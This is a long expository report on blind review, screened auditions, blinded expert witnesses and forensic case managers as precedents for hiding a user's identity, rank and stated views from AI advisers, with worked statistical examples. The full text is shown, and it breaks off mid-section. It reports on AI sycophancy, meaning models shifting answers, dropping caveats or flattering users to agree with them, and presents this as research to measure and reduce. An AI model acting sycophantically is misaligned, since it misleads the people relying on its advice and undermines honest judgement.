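# Blind review and anonymous intermediaries as precedents for AI advice

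## What blinding hides, and from whom

Blinding means withholding information from someone so that it cannot affect their judgement. Medical researchers use it on the patients and doctors in drug trials, journals use it on the referees of papers, and orchestras use it on the panels that hire their players. In all of these, the blinded person is about to judge something. In a smaller group of arrangements, an adviser isn't told who wants the advice. This second use matters more now that people in power consult AI models, which tend to agree with whoever is asking.

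Take a transport minister who wants to know whether a congestion charge will cut traffic in her capital. She can sign the question with her name and office and add that she expects the charge to work. She can sign it and keep her expectation to herself. Or she can send the bare question, with no signature and no opinion. The policy and the traffic are the same each time, so the forecast ought to be much the same too. If the first answer is rosier than the second, her opinion is the likely cause. If the second is rosier than the third, the signature is. (One answer of each kind would prove little, since people and models both vary from one attempt to the next.)

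The adviser can tell from the minister's name who is asking, and so her party and past speeches, and from her office how much power she holds. To separate the two, she would need a fourth version signed only "a cabinet minister". So there are three things to hide: identity, rank and stated views. Researchers who test AI models already vary such cues one at a time. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) treats a user's opinion, claimed level of expertise and use of the first or third person as separate variables, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates users who claim expertise in the subject from those who claim it in another subject or disclaim it. Expertise differs from rank, though, since a minister may know less about traffic than the adviser and still decide the adviser's budget.

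An identity cue is any part of a text that reveals who wrote it, what rank they hold or what they believe. Obvious cues include a signature or the phrase "my department", while "am I right that" reveals an opinion without stating it. Even the question alone is a weak cue, because few people have reason to ask about that charge in that city. Re-identification happens when a reader correctly works out a hidden identity from what remains visible.

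### Some terms that need care

In medicine, "blinding" has a narrower sense. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, uses the word for withholding information about which treatment each participant receives. It also advises against using the phrase "double blind" without defining it. When researchers surveyed authors about 200 trials labelled "double blind", they found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded, and roughly one trial in five had not blinded participants, healthcare providers or data collectors. The guideline recommends naming the people who were blinded and what they did not know, which is a good habit outside medicine as well.

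The terms have more consistent meanings in peer review. In both single-blind and double-blind review, authors do not know who the reviewers are. Reviewers know who the authors are in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. The American national standard for this vocabulary has replaced "blind" with "anonymized" because some regard the older term as ableist, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), a catalogue entry for the standard. The older terms remain common in the research.

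Status bias occurs when someone's rank, fame or affiliation affects a judgement more than it should, given what it reveals about the matter judged. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described one form of it, the Matthew effect, in which credit goes to the best established researchers, as Tomkins and Heavlin recount in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017). Giving weight to status isn't always bias, because status is sometimes informative. An author with a long record of careful experiments has given readers some reason to trust the next one.

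Sycophancy, in an AI model, is a tendency to side with, flatter or agree with the person it is answering, whatever the merits. A model can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and a model that assures her she did not. The model has contradicted her claim and told her what she wanted to hear. A minister who writes that she fears her charge will fail may be inviting the same reassurance.

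The definition of sycophancy is disputed. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that it requires three things: a cue from the user, a shift in the response towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises and due caveats. Suppose the minister's signature prompts the adviser to add a paragraph on her legal power to set the charge. This probably improves the answer, in which case it isn't sycophantic on this test. If the adviser instead drops a warning about drivers diverting into side streets, the answer is sycophantic on this test, even if every remaining sentence is true.

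It is harder to decide how far an honest adviser should change an estimate when the minister states her view. She may have read forecasts that her department has not published, and if so her confidence is evidence. Suppose the adviser, given the bare question, would put the chance of success at 60 per cent, and that her confidence would justify raising it to 65. An adviser who tells her 85 has added 20 points that the evidence does not support. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe a definition of this type, which counts only movement towards the user's position beyond what a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. They note that the rational baseline, 65 per cent in this example, is hard to establish.

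Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy. Forty-four dealt with models that openly give way to a user's error on a checkable point. Only one dealt with the category that includes quiet deference to a user's status, such as softened feedback or lowered standards. Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful for personal gain, but AI researchers have mostly set the motive aside, and much of their work concerns what users claim rather than how powerful they are. The size of this literature is therefore a poor guide to how much is known about AI deference to ministers.

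### Judges who cannot see, and advisers who cannot see

In this report, the asker is the person whose question needs answering, and the adviser is the person or AI model that answers it. Peer review instead has an author, who submits a paper, and a judge, who reads it and accepts or rejects it. Double-blind review hides the author, who is being judged, while removing the minister's signature hides the asker, who is being advised. Most of the evidence on humans concerns hidden authors and candidates, and there are several reasons not to apply it directly to hidden askers.

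Reviewers and advisers differ first in motive. A reviewer who sees a famous name may infer that the paper is good, but the author does not pay her and, under single-blind review, never learns who she is. An adviser usually has reason to please the person asking. A litigant hires the expert witness, and a civil servant hopes the minister will keep listening. A language model has no salary, but companies train such models partly on users' preferences, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes sycophancy as an apparent default result of that training. A change in reviewers' scores when names are hidden mainly measures what reviewers infer from prestige. Whatever its size, it reveals little about the pressure to please a client.

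The drawbacks of blinding also differ between peer review and advice. A reviewer can read the whole paper, and the author's name is at best a shortcut to judging its quality. An asker's position, however, is often part of the question. A minister worried about traffic can change the law, while a shopkeeper with the same worry can only change his delivery times. An adviser who doesn't know which of them is asking may be unbiased and still give useless advice. Forensic scientists have argued over this problem for years. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, calls it contextual ignorance and contrasts it with contextual bias, the distortion that comes from knowing too much about a case.

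Blind review and AI advice differ even more in how they can treat stated views. An author's opinion makes up much or all of a paper, so no editor could remove it and leave anything to review, but it is easy to remove an asker's opinion from a question. Trials of double-blind review test the removal of names and institutions but not opinions, so they have no equivalent of the difference between the minister's first version and her second.

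### The precedents

Blinding requires an intermediary, meaning a person, office or program that passes a question from asker to adviser and decides what the adviser sees. Robertson (2016), in *Why Blinding?*, describes blinding as a division of labour in which some people hold information that others lack and the system still does its job. He distinguishes it from prohibition, professionalism and disclosure. For the minister, these would mean forbidding her to state a view, trusting the adviser to be frank, or publishing the fact that she asked. With blinding, she is free to hold her view and the adviser needs no special courage, but the intermediary becomes powerful, because whoever edits the question can also distort it.

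Four of the precedents hide the identity of the person being judged. In double-blind peer review, the organisers of a journal or conference give reviewers a paper without its authors' names. In a screened audition, a musician plays behind a partition while the panel listens. Some employers remove names and other personal details from job applications before a recruiter reads them. In the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert forecasts, a facilitator circulates the panel's estimates without saying who made them, and the members then revise their own.

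The other precedents hide an asker, wholly or in part. In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed that an intermediary choose expert witnesses, who would give their opinions without knowing which side of the lawsuit had requested them. Under the procedure in the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, the expert writes the opinion before learning who the client is. Thompson's forensic "case manager" talks to detectives and knows the whole investigation, but gives the laboratory analyst only the facts that bear on the test, such as the type of surface a fingerprint came from. In government, staff carry questions from leaders to intelligence analysts, and may or may not pass on who asked and what answer the leader would welcome. The newest precedent is the blinded copy, a fresh run of the same AI model on a version of the question with identity cues removed.

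| Precedent | Who judges or answers | What stays hidden | Who does the hiding | Hidden person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind peer review | Reviewers | Authors' names and institutions | Journal or conference organisers | Judged |
| Screened auditions | Hiring panel | Who is playing | The orchestra | Judged |
| Anonymous job applications | Recruiter | Name and personal details | Employer or its software | Judged |
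| Delphi panels | Fellow panel members | Who gave which estimate | Facilitator | Judged |
| Blinded court experts | Expert witness | Which party is asking | Intermediary | Advised |
| Forensic case manager | Laboratory analyst | The suspect's story and the detectives' hopes | Case manager | Both: suspect judged, detectives advised |
| Staffed intelligence requests | Analysts | Sometimes the leader's name or preference | Staff | Advised |
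| Blinded copy | AI model | Who the user is or which side the user takes | Program or model that rewrites the question | Advised |

The forensic row does not fit neatly. An analyst who knows that detectives are sure the suspect is guilty has learned something about both the suspect and the people who want the result, and either could change how she reads a smudged print. When a client is involved, researchers who study expert witnesses call the second influence an allegiance effect, meaning a shift in an expert's opinion towards the side the expert believes is the client.

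### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some of the case for blinding is theoretical. In a 2010 article, Robertson uses game theory to argue that a litigant risks little by consulting a blinded expert, because the rules protecting a lawyer's preparatory work let the litigant keep an unwelcome opinion private. An argument like this can show why self-interested people might accept a scheme, but how far experts' opinions move when they know who is paying has to be measured.

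Randomised trials measure the effect of authors' names most cleanly, because chance alone decides which reviewers see them. Tomkins, Heavlin and a colleague randomly split the reviewers for a 2017 computer-science conference into two groups, showed only one group the authors' names and institutions, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. Apart from chance, any systematic difference between the groups' scores must therefore come from seeing that information. The trial can't show which group's scores were more accurate, because there is no independent measure of the papers' quality. It also can't identify which individual reviews were swayed by a famous name.

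Institutional records, such as the results of past auditions, cover real decisions over long periods, with careers at stake. Their weakness is that nobody assigned the screens at random. An orchestra that started using a screen may have changed how it advertised vacancies in the same year, and the analyst has to separate the effects of the two changes.

Surveys can show what people believe. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts about AI sycophancy and found that 94.3 per cent considered it a significant problem, though they disagreed about which behaviours counted as sycophancy. Surveys are much less reliable for finding out whether a name swayed the respondent, because people are bad at recognising what influences them. Thompson recounts a consumer study in which people judging four pairs of socks tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but denied that position had affected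 their choice.

Historical cases show how an arrangement worked in practice and how old the idea is. Thompson quotes an 1894 treatise on document examination in which William Hagan advised that the expert should, if possible, not know what result the hiring party wanted. Such cases don't show how the same expert would have judged the same document knowing what the client wanted.

Because a fresh run of an AI model has no memory of earlier runs, experimenters can test whether a label changes the verdict in a single dispute, which no trial on people can do. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, experimenters change the user's stance and hold the task fixed. In the other, they record the model's position first and then apply pressure. Christian and Mazor used the first design. They wrote 60 disputes between two parties and included both accounts in full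 in every prompt. They varied only which account was labeled "my side" and which came first, for 240 prompts in all. The blinded copy of the model received the same two accounts under labels such as "Person D's side".

The experiment is precise but narrow. Christian and Mazor tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, and developers replace such models quickly. In the disputes, they varied whose side the user was on but not the user's rank, so their experiment is far more relevant to the minister's stated view than to her office.

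## Why hiding a name can improve a judgement, and when it makes it worse

A perfectly rational judge of a finished paper can't do worse by knowing who wrote it, because she can ignore the name. Hiding the name may still help for other reasons. Judges may give names more weight than they deserve, authors may work harder when their names can't help or hurt them, and advisers may adjust their answers towards what they think the asker believes. Economists have modelled all three effects, and whether blinding helps depends on the details.

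### A worked example

Suppose a journal receives papers from two equally large groups of authors, one at famous universities and one at other universities. Paper quality averages 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, so the overall average is 0. Within each group, quality has a variance of 1. The groups therefore overlap enough that a random paper from the less famous group is better than a random paper from the other about one time in four.

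A reviewer has to estimate a paper's quality, which she can't see directly. She reads the paper and forms an impression, which equals its true quality plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. This error covers whatever makes two reviewers disagree about the same paper, such as haste, taste or gaps in their knowledge. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between her estimate and the true quality, measures how inaccurate her estimates are.

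A sighted reviewer sees the university and may use it correctly. Quality within each group and the error in her impressions both have a variance of 1, so she should then give equal weight to her impression and the group's average. Her estimate is half her impression, plus 0.25 for a famous university or minus 0.25 for any other. Her mean squared error is (1 × 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.50.

A blind reviewer faces a wider spread of quality because she doesn't know which group a paper came from. The variance is now 1.25, which is 1 within the groups plus 0.25 (the square of 0.5) between them. Her best weighted average puts a weight of 1.25 / 2.25, or 0.556, on her impression and the rest on the overall average of 0. Her mean squared error is (1.25 × 1) / (1.25 + 1), also 0.556, which is 0.056 higher than if she knew the university. A more elaborate rule would lower her error by less than 0.001.

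Now suppose the sighted reviewer favours famous universities, adding an undeserved amount b to their papers and subtracting b from the rest. This raises the mean squared error to 0.50 + b², so blinding improves accuracy when b² exceeds 0.056, or b exceeds about 0.24. The correct adjustment was 0.25, so the reviewer has to give the university about twice the weight it deserves before hiding it helps. This is an easy mistake to make. A reviewer who knows that famous universities are 0.5 above average, and simply adds 0.5, overshoots by 0.25. If she is unfair to only one of the groups, the threshold rises to 0.33, because her estimates for the other half of the papers are unbiased.

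The threshold also depends on how clearly the paper shows its quality and on where the bias comes from. A reviewer may show favouritism by adding points for prestige after she has weighed the evidence. Or she may mistakenly believe that the two groups lie further from the average than they do, and weigh that belief like any other evidence.

| Variance of the reviewer's error | Mean squared error, sighted and unbiased | Mean squared error, blind | Blinding helps if favouritism exceeds | Blinding helps if she overstates each group's distance from average by more than |
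|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (clear evidence) | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 4 (murky evidence) | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

When reviewers can judge the work well, the name adds little information, so even mild favouritism is reason enough to hide it. If the problem is a reviewer's false beliefs about universities, the clarity of the evidence hardly matters, because the better she can judge the paper, the less she relies on those beliefs. She has to think the gap between the groups is nearly double its true size before blinding helps.

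### Status as information and status as bias

Even the unbiased sighted reviewer treats equal papers unequally. If two papers both have quality 1, on average she rates the one from a famous university at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. A blind reviewer rates both at 0.556, but she underrates the famous group by 0.22 on average and overrates the other group by the same amount. Someone who cares about equal treatment for equal papers and someone who cares about accuracy can therefore reasonably disagree about blinding.

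When blinding narrows a gap, it proves that judges were using the name, but not that they were misusing it. Suppose the journal in the example accepts every paper that the reviewer expects to be above average. With an unbiased reviewer who sees the name, it accepts 76 per cent of papers from famous universities and 24 per cent of the others. With a blind reviewer, the figures are 64 and 36 per cent. The gap shrinks from 52 points to 28, even though neither reviewer is biased.

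To find out whether reviewers misused the authors' names, researchers have to check the quality of the papers they accept. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, did this at a computational neuroscience conference, where 245 reviewers scored 657 short summaries of papers. Each summary went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Blinding cut the score gap between students and more senior authors by over 60 per cent, and the gap between highly ranked institutions and the rest by about 30 per cent. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have accepted had done about as well as those the other reviewers would have accepted.

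That result favours blinding, but it doesn't show that the names were uninformative. Uchida could rule out only an average difference of more than about five citations, or 0.1 of a standard deviation. In the worked example, where the university is informative, blinding lowers the average quality of accepted papers from 0.70 to 0.67, about 0.03 of a standard deviation. Uchida would not have detected a loss that small. It is safer to conclude that the conference lost little, if anything, by hiding names.

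Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference, asking reviewers to predict how papers would fare, to separate the possible reasons for the gaps. Reviewers may hold accurate or inaccurate beliefs about quality, pursue a different goal such as picking good speakers, or simply prefer some authors to others. Uchida estimates that students scored lower mostly because of reviewers' views about other goals, particularly the quality of the talk, and partly because reviewers misjudged the papers. Neither reason explained the gap between institutions. Uchida regards that unexplained gap as consistent with a plain preference for top-ranked institutions, though it could also reflect factors the experiment didn't measure.

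The same comparison applies to hiding who is asking. Knowing that the asker is the transport minister barely helps in forecasting whether a congestion charge will cut traffic, so for that forecast even a slight bias is reason enough to hide her position. But advice on what she should do depends on her powers, so her position is relevant there.

### When authors respond to the rules

The worked example takes the papers as given, but authors decide how hard to work, partly based on how they expect reviewers to treat them. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an unprejudiced evaluator who chooses between blind and informed review at the outset but can't commit to a standard of acceptance. Under informed review, she sees the author's ability along with an imperfect signal of the project's quality.

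By the time a reviewer sees a project, the author has already done the work, so the reviewer has no reason to think about incentives and applies whatever standard picks the best projects. In the worked example, that means accepting a paper from a famous university if her impression of it is above −0.5, and a paper from anywhere else only if her impression is above 0.5. Taylor and Yildirim show that standards set this way are too strict for authors of low ability, who may decide that there is little point in trying, and too lenient for authors of high ability, who can get by with less effort.

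Blind review holds everyone to the same standard. With a cut-off of 0 for both groups in the worked example, a slight improvement to a paper raises its chance of acceptance by about a fifth more than it would under sighted review. Blinding can therefore improve results even when the judge is unbiased, but only if authors can change their papers in response. The evaluator still loses useful information about ability, so the benefit of extra effort has to outweigh the harm from less accurate selection.

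In Taylor and Yildirim's model, the evaluator prefers blind review when most authors are able, when authors value acceptance highly, or when the signal of quality is precise. If most authors are able, choosing between them matters less and their effort matters more. If the signal is precise, knowing the author's ability tells her little more. When the opposite holds, she does better if she sees the names.

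In *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, an Oxford discussion paper, Droege (2019) models prejudice and effort together to explain why orchestras hired more women after they began using screens. Goldin and Rouse (2000) documented that pattern in *Orchestrating Impartiality*. In Droege's model, a musician has an ability of 1 or 2 and chooses an effort of 1 or 2, which determines the quality of the performance. Effort is easier for able musicians. The panel values performance plus ability, but subtracts a penalty of between 0 and 2 if the musician is a woman, and everyone knows the size of the penalty. In an informed audition, the panel sees a CV that reveals ability and gender. In a blind audition, it hears only the music. In both cases, it can turn the applicant down and take a substitute of unpredictable quality.

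When an unprejudiced panel can see CVs, only able musicians audition, and they prepare hard. If the panel uses a screen and at least a third of the pool is able, weaker musicians also audition and prepare hard enough to sound the same, so the panel can no longer tell them apart. The screen has no prejudice to remove and only weakens selection by ability. When half the pool is able, the panel's expected gain over taking the substitute drops from 0.50 to 0.375.

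A penalty of 1.5 reverses the result. In an informed audition, an able woman has a 29 per cent chance of the job if she prepares lightly and 57 per cent if she prepares hard, and the improvement isn't worth the work. An able man has a 71 per cent chance without much preparation, so he doesn't prepare hard either. Behind a screen, anyone who plays well has a 79 per cent chance and anyone who plays poorly has 21 per cent, so able musicians of both sexes prepare hard and weaker ones don't audition. The panel's expected gain rises from about 0.05 to 0.39, even though that figure counts its distaste for hiring women as a loss.

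In the basic model, the screen is always the better choice once the penalty exceeds 1.2. But this result is fragile because it depends on weaker musicians staying away, and they are almost indifferent between staying away and auditioning. If poorly prepared musicians have more than about a 4 per cent chance of sounding excellent on the day, some will turn up. With a 10 per cent chance, Droege finds that a strongly prejudiced panel can be sure of gaining from the screen only if more than about 46 per cent of the pool is able.

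Droege's model also separates two explanations for a rise in the number of women hired. If the panel's prejudice is mild, the screen helps the weaker women, who can now pass for able musicians. If the prejudice is strong, the screen helps the able women instead. Counting the women hired can't show which explanation is right, so a fair test of the screen also needs to measure how well the new players perform.

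### Advisers who aim at the boss's opinion

An adviser may want to agree with the person asking, and none of this describes that situation. Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, gives the classic model of that wish, and the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains plainly how it works.

A boss needs an estimate, such as the percentage by which a charge will cut traffic. The harder her adviser works on it, the smaller his error. She has a rougher estimate of her own. No one will ever learn the true number, so she can check his estimate only against hers, and she rewards him for coming close to it.

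This arrangement works well until the adviser gets a clue about what she thinks. Before that, her estimate is the truth plus an error he can't predict, so his best guess at her estimate is his best guess at the truth. The reward therefore encourages him to work hard and report honestly.

Suppose an adviser's own work points to a 10 per cent fall in traffic, with an error variance of 1, while his boss's estimate has an error variance of 4. He hears from office gossip that she expects 14 per cent, and the gossip has an error variance of 5 as a guide to her view. As evidence about traffic, the gossip has a variance of 9, because it contains her error as well as its own. An honest adviser would therefore give it a tenth of the weight and report 10.4 per cent. If he is rewarded for matching her opinion, he reports 12 instead. His own figure differs from her opinion with a variance of 1 + 4, or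 5, so it is exactly as good a guide to her opinion as the gossip, and he weights the two equally. The extra 1.6 points come from the reward and have nothing to do with traffic. If she announces that she expects 14, he reports 14 and has no reason to do any work.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that the urge to conform tends to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the trade-off between incentives and honesty isn't inevitable. Under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth. This answers Prendergast in theory, but it is less useful to a minister, who can't rewrite the contract of everyone who advises her.

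Keeping quiet is a simpler remedy. According to *Why Yes Men*, a boss in the position Prendergast describes should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, yet most bosses with yes-men make their opinions plain. The post offers two speculative explanations: bosses want to display dominance, or their superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If either is right, many of the people who would benefit most from a blinded adviser won't want one.

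### When the adviser guesses

Hiding the boss's opinion takes away the adviser's target and leaves his reasons for wanting to hit it. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, provide a formula that makes the difference clear. In their model a manager declares her opinion, a number between 0 and 1, and a worker then reports his. She favours workers who seem to agree with her, and her appraisal affects their pay. The worker's best report is a weighted average:

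reported opinion = (k × manager's opinion + c × own opinion) / (k + c)

Here k rises with the influence of the manager's appraisal on the worker's pay and falls with the penalty she faces for favouritism, while c is 1 plus the cost of the effort he puts into his job. If k and c are equal, a worker whose own estimate is 0.4 and who hears the manager say 0.8 will report 0.6.

Now suppose she keeps her opinion to herself. Because her favour declines with the square of the distance between their opinions, the worker does best by putting his expectation of her opinion into the same formula, with the same weights. If her party campaigned for the charge and he presumes that she is at 0.8, he reports 0.6, as before. If he presumes 0.5, he reports 0.45. Secrecy can change the opinion he adjusts his report towards, but he gives that opinion less weight only if k is smaller, meaning that his pay depends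 less on her approval.

Hiding her name as well goes further, because he then has to presume the opinion of a typical asker. His answer no longer depends on who is asking, which is an improvement. But it may still be biased towards that presumed opinion, and the bias is now the same for everybody. An experiment that compares the answers given to different askers would find no difference and could easily miss this bias.

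In other models, people conform even when nobody has declared an opinion. Nyman and Cummins find that competing for a prize can lead employees to make investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an adviser who wants much the same things as the decision-maker, but gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting every option. Because she may reject them all, he leans towards whichever option looks better to her, even when both of them would be better off with another. An adviser who knows that a dull change to parking rules would work best may recommend the congestion charge because the minister is more likely to approve it. Removing the minister's name wouldn't help if any reader would find the charge more plausible.

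Psychologists have directly tested how a known audience affects judgement, in experiments on accountability. Hiding the minister's opinion from an AI model removes a cue, but the model keeps any tendency to agree that it acquired in training.

### Conditions to check against the evidence

For hidden authors and candidates, the models predict that blinding improves judgement under these conditions:

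- Judges who see the name give it about twice the weight it deserves, or more. The evidence for this has to include the later quality of the people or papers chosen, since a narrower gap between groups isn't enough.
- The work shows its quality clearly. Where judges play favourites, blinding should do more good with full papers and live performances than with short abstracts or CVs.
- The pool is strong, or the weak have good reason to stay out of it.
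- Candidates know about the blinding before they prepare. Trials that hide the names on finished papers can't detect any change in effort, so they may understate the benefit.
- The name stays hidden, which every one of these models assumes.

For hidden askers, the conditions are different:

- The adviser's answer moves towards the asker's view by more than that view is worth as evidence.
- The adviser can't work out the view from what remains, and doesn't fall back on a strong presumption about what askers want to hear.
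- The question has the same best answer whoever is asking.

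## Peer review with and without authors' names

Journals and conferences provide most of the evidence on hiding authors' names, because an editor can easily send the same paper to some reviewers with the author's name and to others without it. Some researchers have sent one manuscript to hundreds of reviewers under different names. Others have used all the papers submitted to a journal or conference and varied which reviewers saw the names. Using a single manuscript gives a sharper comparison, while using all submissions is closer to ordinary reviewing.

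These studies show how an author's name changes a reader's opinion of a paper. None of them hides the identity of someone asking for advice, so they don't show how far an adviser will shift the advice to suit that person.

### One manuscript under several names

In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci published an experiment on peer review. With the original authors' permission, they took twelve prestigious papers, replaced the authors with invented people at invented, obscure institutions, and sent each paper back to the journal that had already published it. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, as Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin recount in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). The remaining nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight, often because reviewers saw serious flaws in the methods.

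Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, so we can't tell whether the unfamiliar names caused the rejections. Good papers often fail on a second attempt anyway. When a leading machine-learning conference, then called NIPS, had two committees review some of its submissions in parallel, the results implied that a second round of selection would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

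In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, Okike and colleagues compared reviewers who saw the authors' names on a manuscript with reviewers who saw the same manuscript without them. With the help of an orthopaedics journal, they fabricated a manuscript about communication training in operating theatres and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. They invited 256 reviewers, of whom 119 completed a review.

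The reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable. On Tomkins and colleagues' figures, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) by about 3.1, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into a 76 per cent chance. But the trial used only one manuscript, with two very eminent names, and more than half of the invited reviewers never finished. It also had no version by an unknown author, so it can't show whether being unknown puts an author at a disadvantage.

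Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) added that version in *Nobel and novice*. Their manuscript was a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Palan points out in *What's in a name?* that both worked at Chapman University, so their names differed in fame but not in institution.

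The researchers invited 3,300 people to review the paper, and each invitation named Smith, Inoua or nobody. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5 per cent agreed when they saw Smith's name, 30.7 per cent when they saw no name and 28.5 per cent when they saw Inoua's. Fame therefore attracts reviewers before they have read the paper. This could distort a comparison of their verdicts, because people who agree to review a laureate's work may already admire him. To avoid this, Huber and colleagues took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave each of them a version that listed only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

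With the laureate Smith's name on the paper, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection. That rose to 48 per cent with no name and 65 per cent with the name of Inoua, who was unknown. Compared with no name, Smith's name cut the odds of rejection by a factor of about 3.1, close to the effect in the orthopaedics trial.

Reviewers may reasonably give some weight to a laureate's name, but these reviewers had the whole paper to read. A drop from 65 to 23 per cent is hard to justify unless reviewers can tell very little about a paper by reading it.

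The experiment still has limits. It used only one paper, and a Nobel prize is about as much status as an academic can have. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in an experiment. And the two names may suggest different nationalities or ethnic backgrounds, so part of the penalty for Inoua may not be due to fame.

Milder signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author came from a high-status country or university. They found only weak evidence that either made a difference. The ratings had no real consequences, though. *The present and future of peer review*, a review article, reports that when reviewers of actual submissions to a medical conference could see who had written the abstracts,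 they favoured prestigious American institutions.

### A full set of submissions

Rebecca Blank ran the classic trial at the *American Economic Review* from 1987 to 1989 and published it in 1991. She randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well under both. Authors at institutions in between, foreign authors, and authors outside universities did better when reviewers could see who they were.

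Uchida reproduces Blank's acceptance rates for 1,088 of the papers, grouped by the rank of the author's institution:

| Author's institution | Papers | Accepted when reviewers saw names | Accepted when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 149 | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Ranked 6 to 20 | 274 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Next tier | 239 | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Lowest tier | 426 | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Hiding authors' names didn't reduce acceptances for those at the top five institutions, but it cut them by about a third for those in the next two tiers. It appears that papers from the best-known departments didn't need the help of a respected affiliation, while in the tiers just below, it made up for some weaknesses in the papers.

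Treating the top 20 as one group hides this pattern. The group had a 13.5-point advantage over everyone else when reviewers saw names and an 11.5-point advantage when they didn't. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a two-point change. Those figures alone would suggest that blinding did almost nothing.

The trial's main weakness is that each paper went through only one kind of review, so any difference in quality between the two sets of papers adds noise to Blank's comparison. At the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), Tomkins and colleagues avoided this by giving each paper two sighted and two blind reviewers. Their trial covered 500 papers, with 121 sighted and 121 blind reviewers. WSDM accepted 15.6 per cent of its submissions that year.

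Before writing reviews, reviewers at WSDM bid for the papers they would like to read. Those who could see the authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't. Their bids also slightly favoured papers from prestigious employers. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a bid by 1.13 for papers from the world's top 50 computer-science universities, and by 1.17 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. It did not reliably increase bids for papers by famous authors.

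The effects on scores were larger. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had at least 100 publications and at least three earlier papers at the same conference. Among papers that the blind reviewers rated equally, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score from a sighted reviewer by 1.63. A top university multiplied them by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. In the fitted model, an average paper with none of these advantages had about a 14 per cent chance of a positive score. A famous author raised this to 21 per cent, a top university to 20 per cent and a top company to 25 per cent.

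These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for famous authors runs from about 1.05 to 2.5, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Sighted reviewers gave almost the same average scores as blind reviewers, so if the estimates are right, famous authors' gains were offset by other authors' losses.

The trial ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show whether authors' names changed the final decisions. Everyone saw the names during the discussion. Reviewers who had started out blind then changed 41 scores, and those who had seen the names from the start changed 32, a difference that chance could explain. This is weak evidence that reviewers can form an opinion without names and keep it after learning them.

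### The dispute over the WSDM figures

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), argue that the WSDM analysis can find bias where there is none. To compare papers of equal quality, Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to measure quality. But two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors also tend to write better papers, such noisy scores will capture only part of that difference in quality, and the rest will look like an effect of their fame.

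We can work out the size of the error in the earlier example, where papers from two groups of universities differ by one point in average quality. Suppose each reviewer's error has a variance of 2, which gives two reviewers about the same correlation as at WSDM. The average of two blind scores then has an error variance of 1, equal to the variance of quality within each group. If a paper from each group gets the same blind average, the true quality of the one from the famous university is half a point higher on average, because a high score in the weaker group is more likely to be due to luck.

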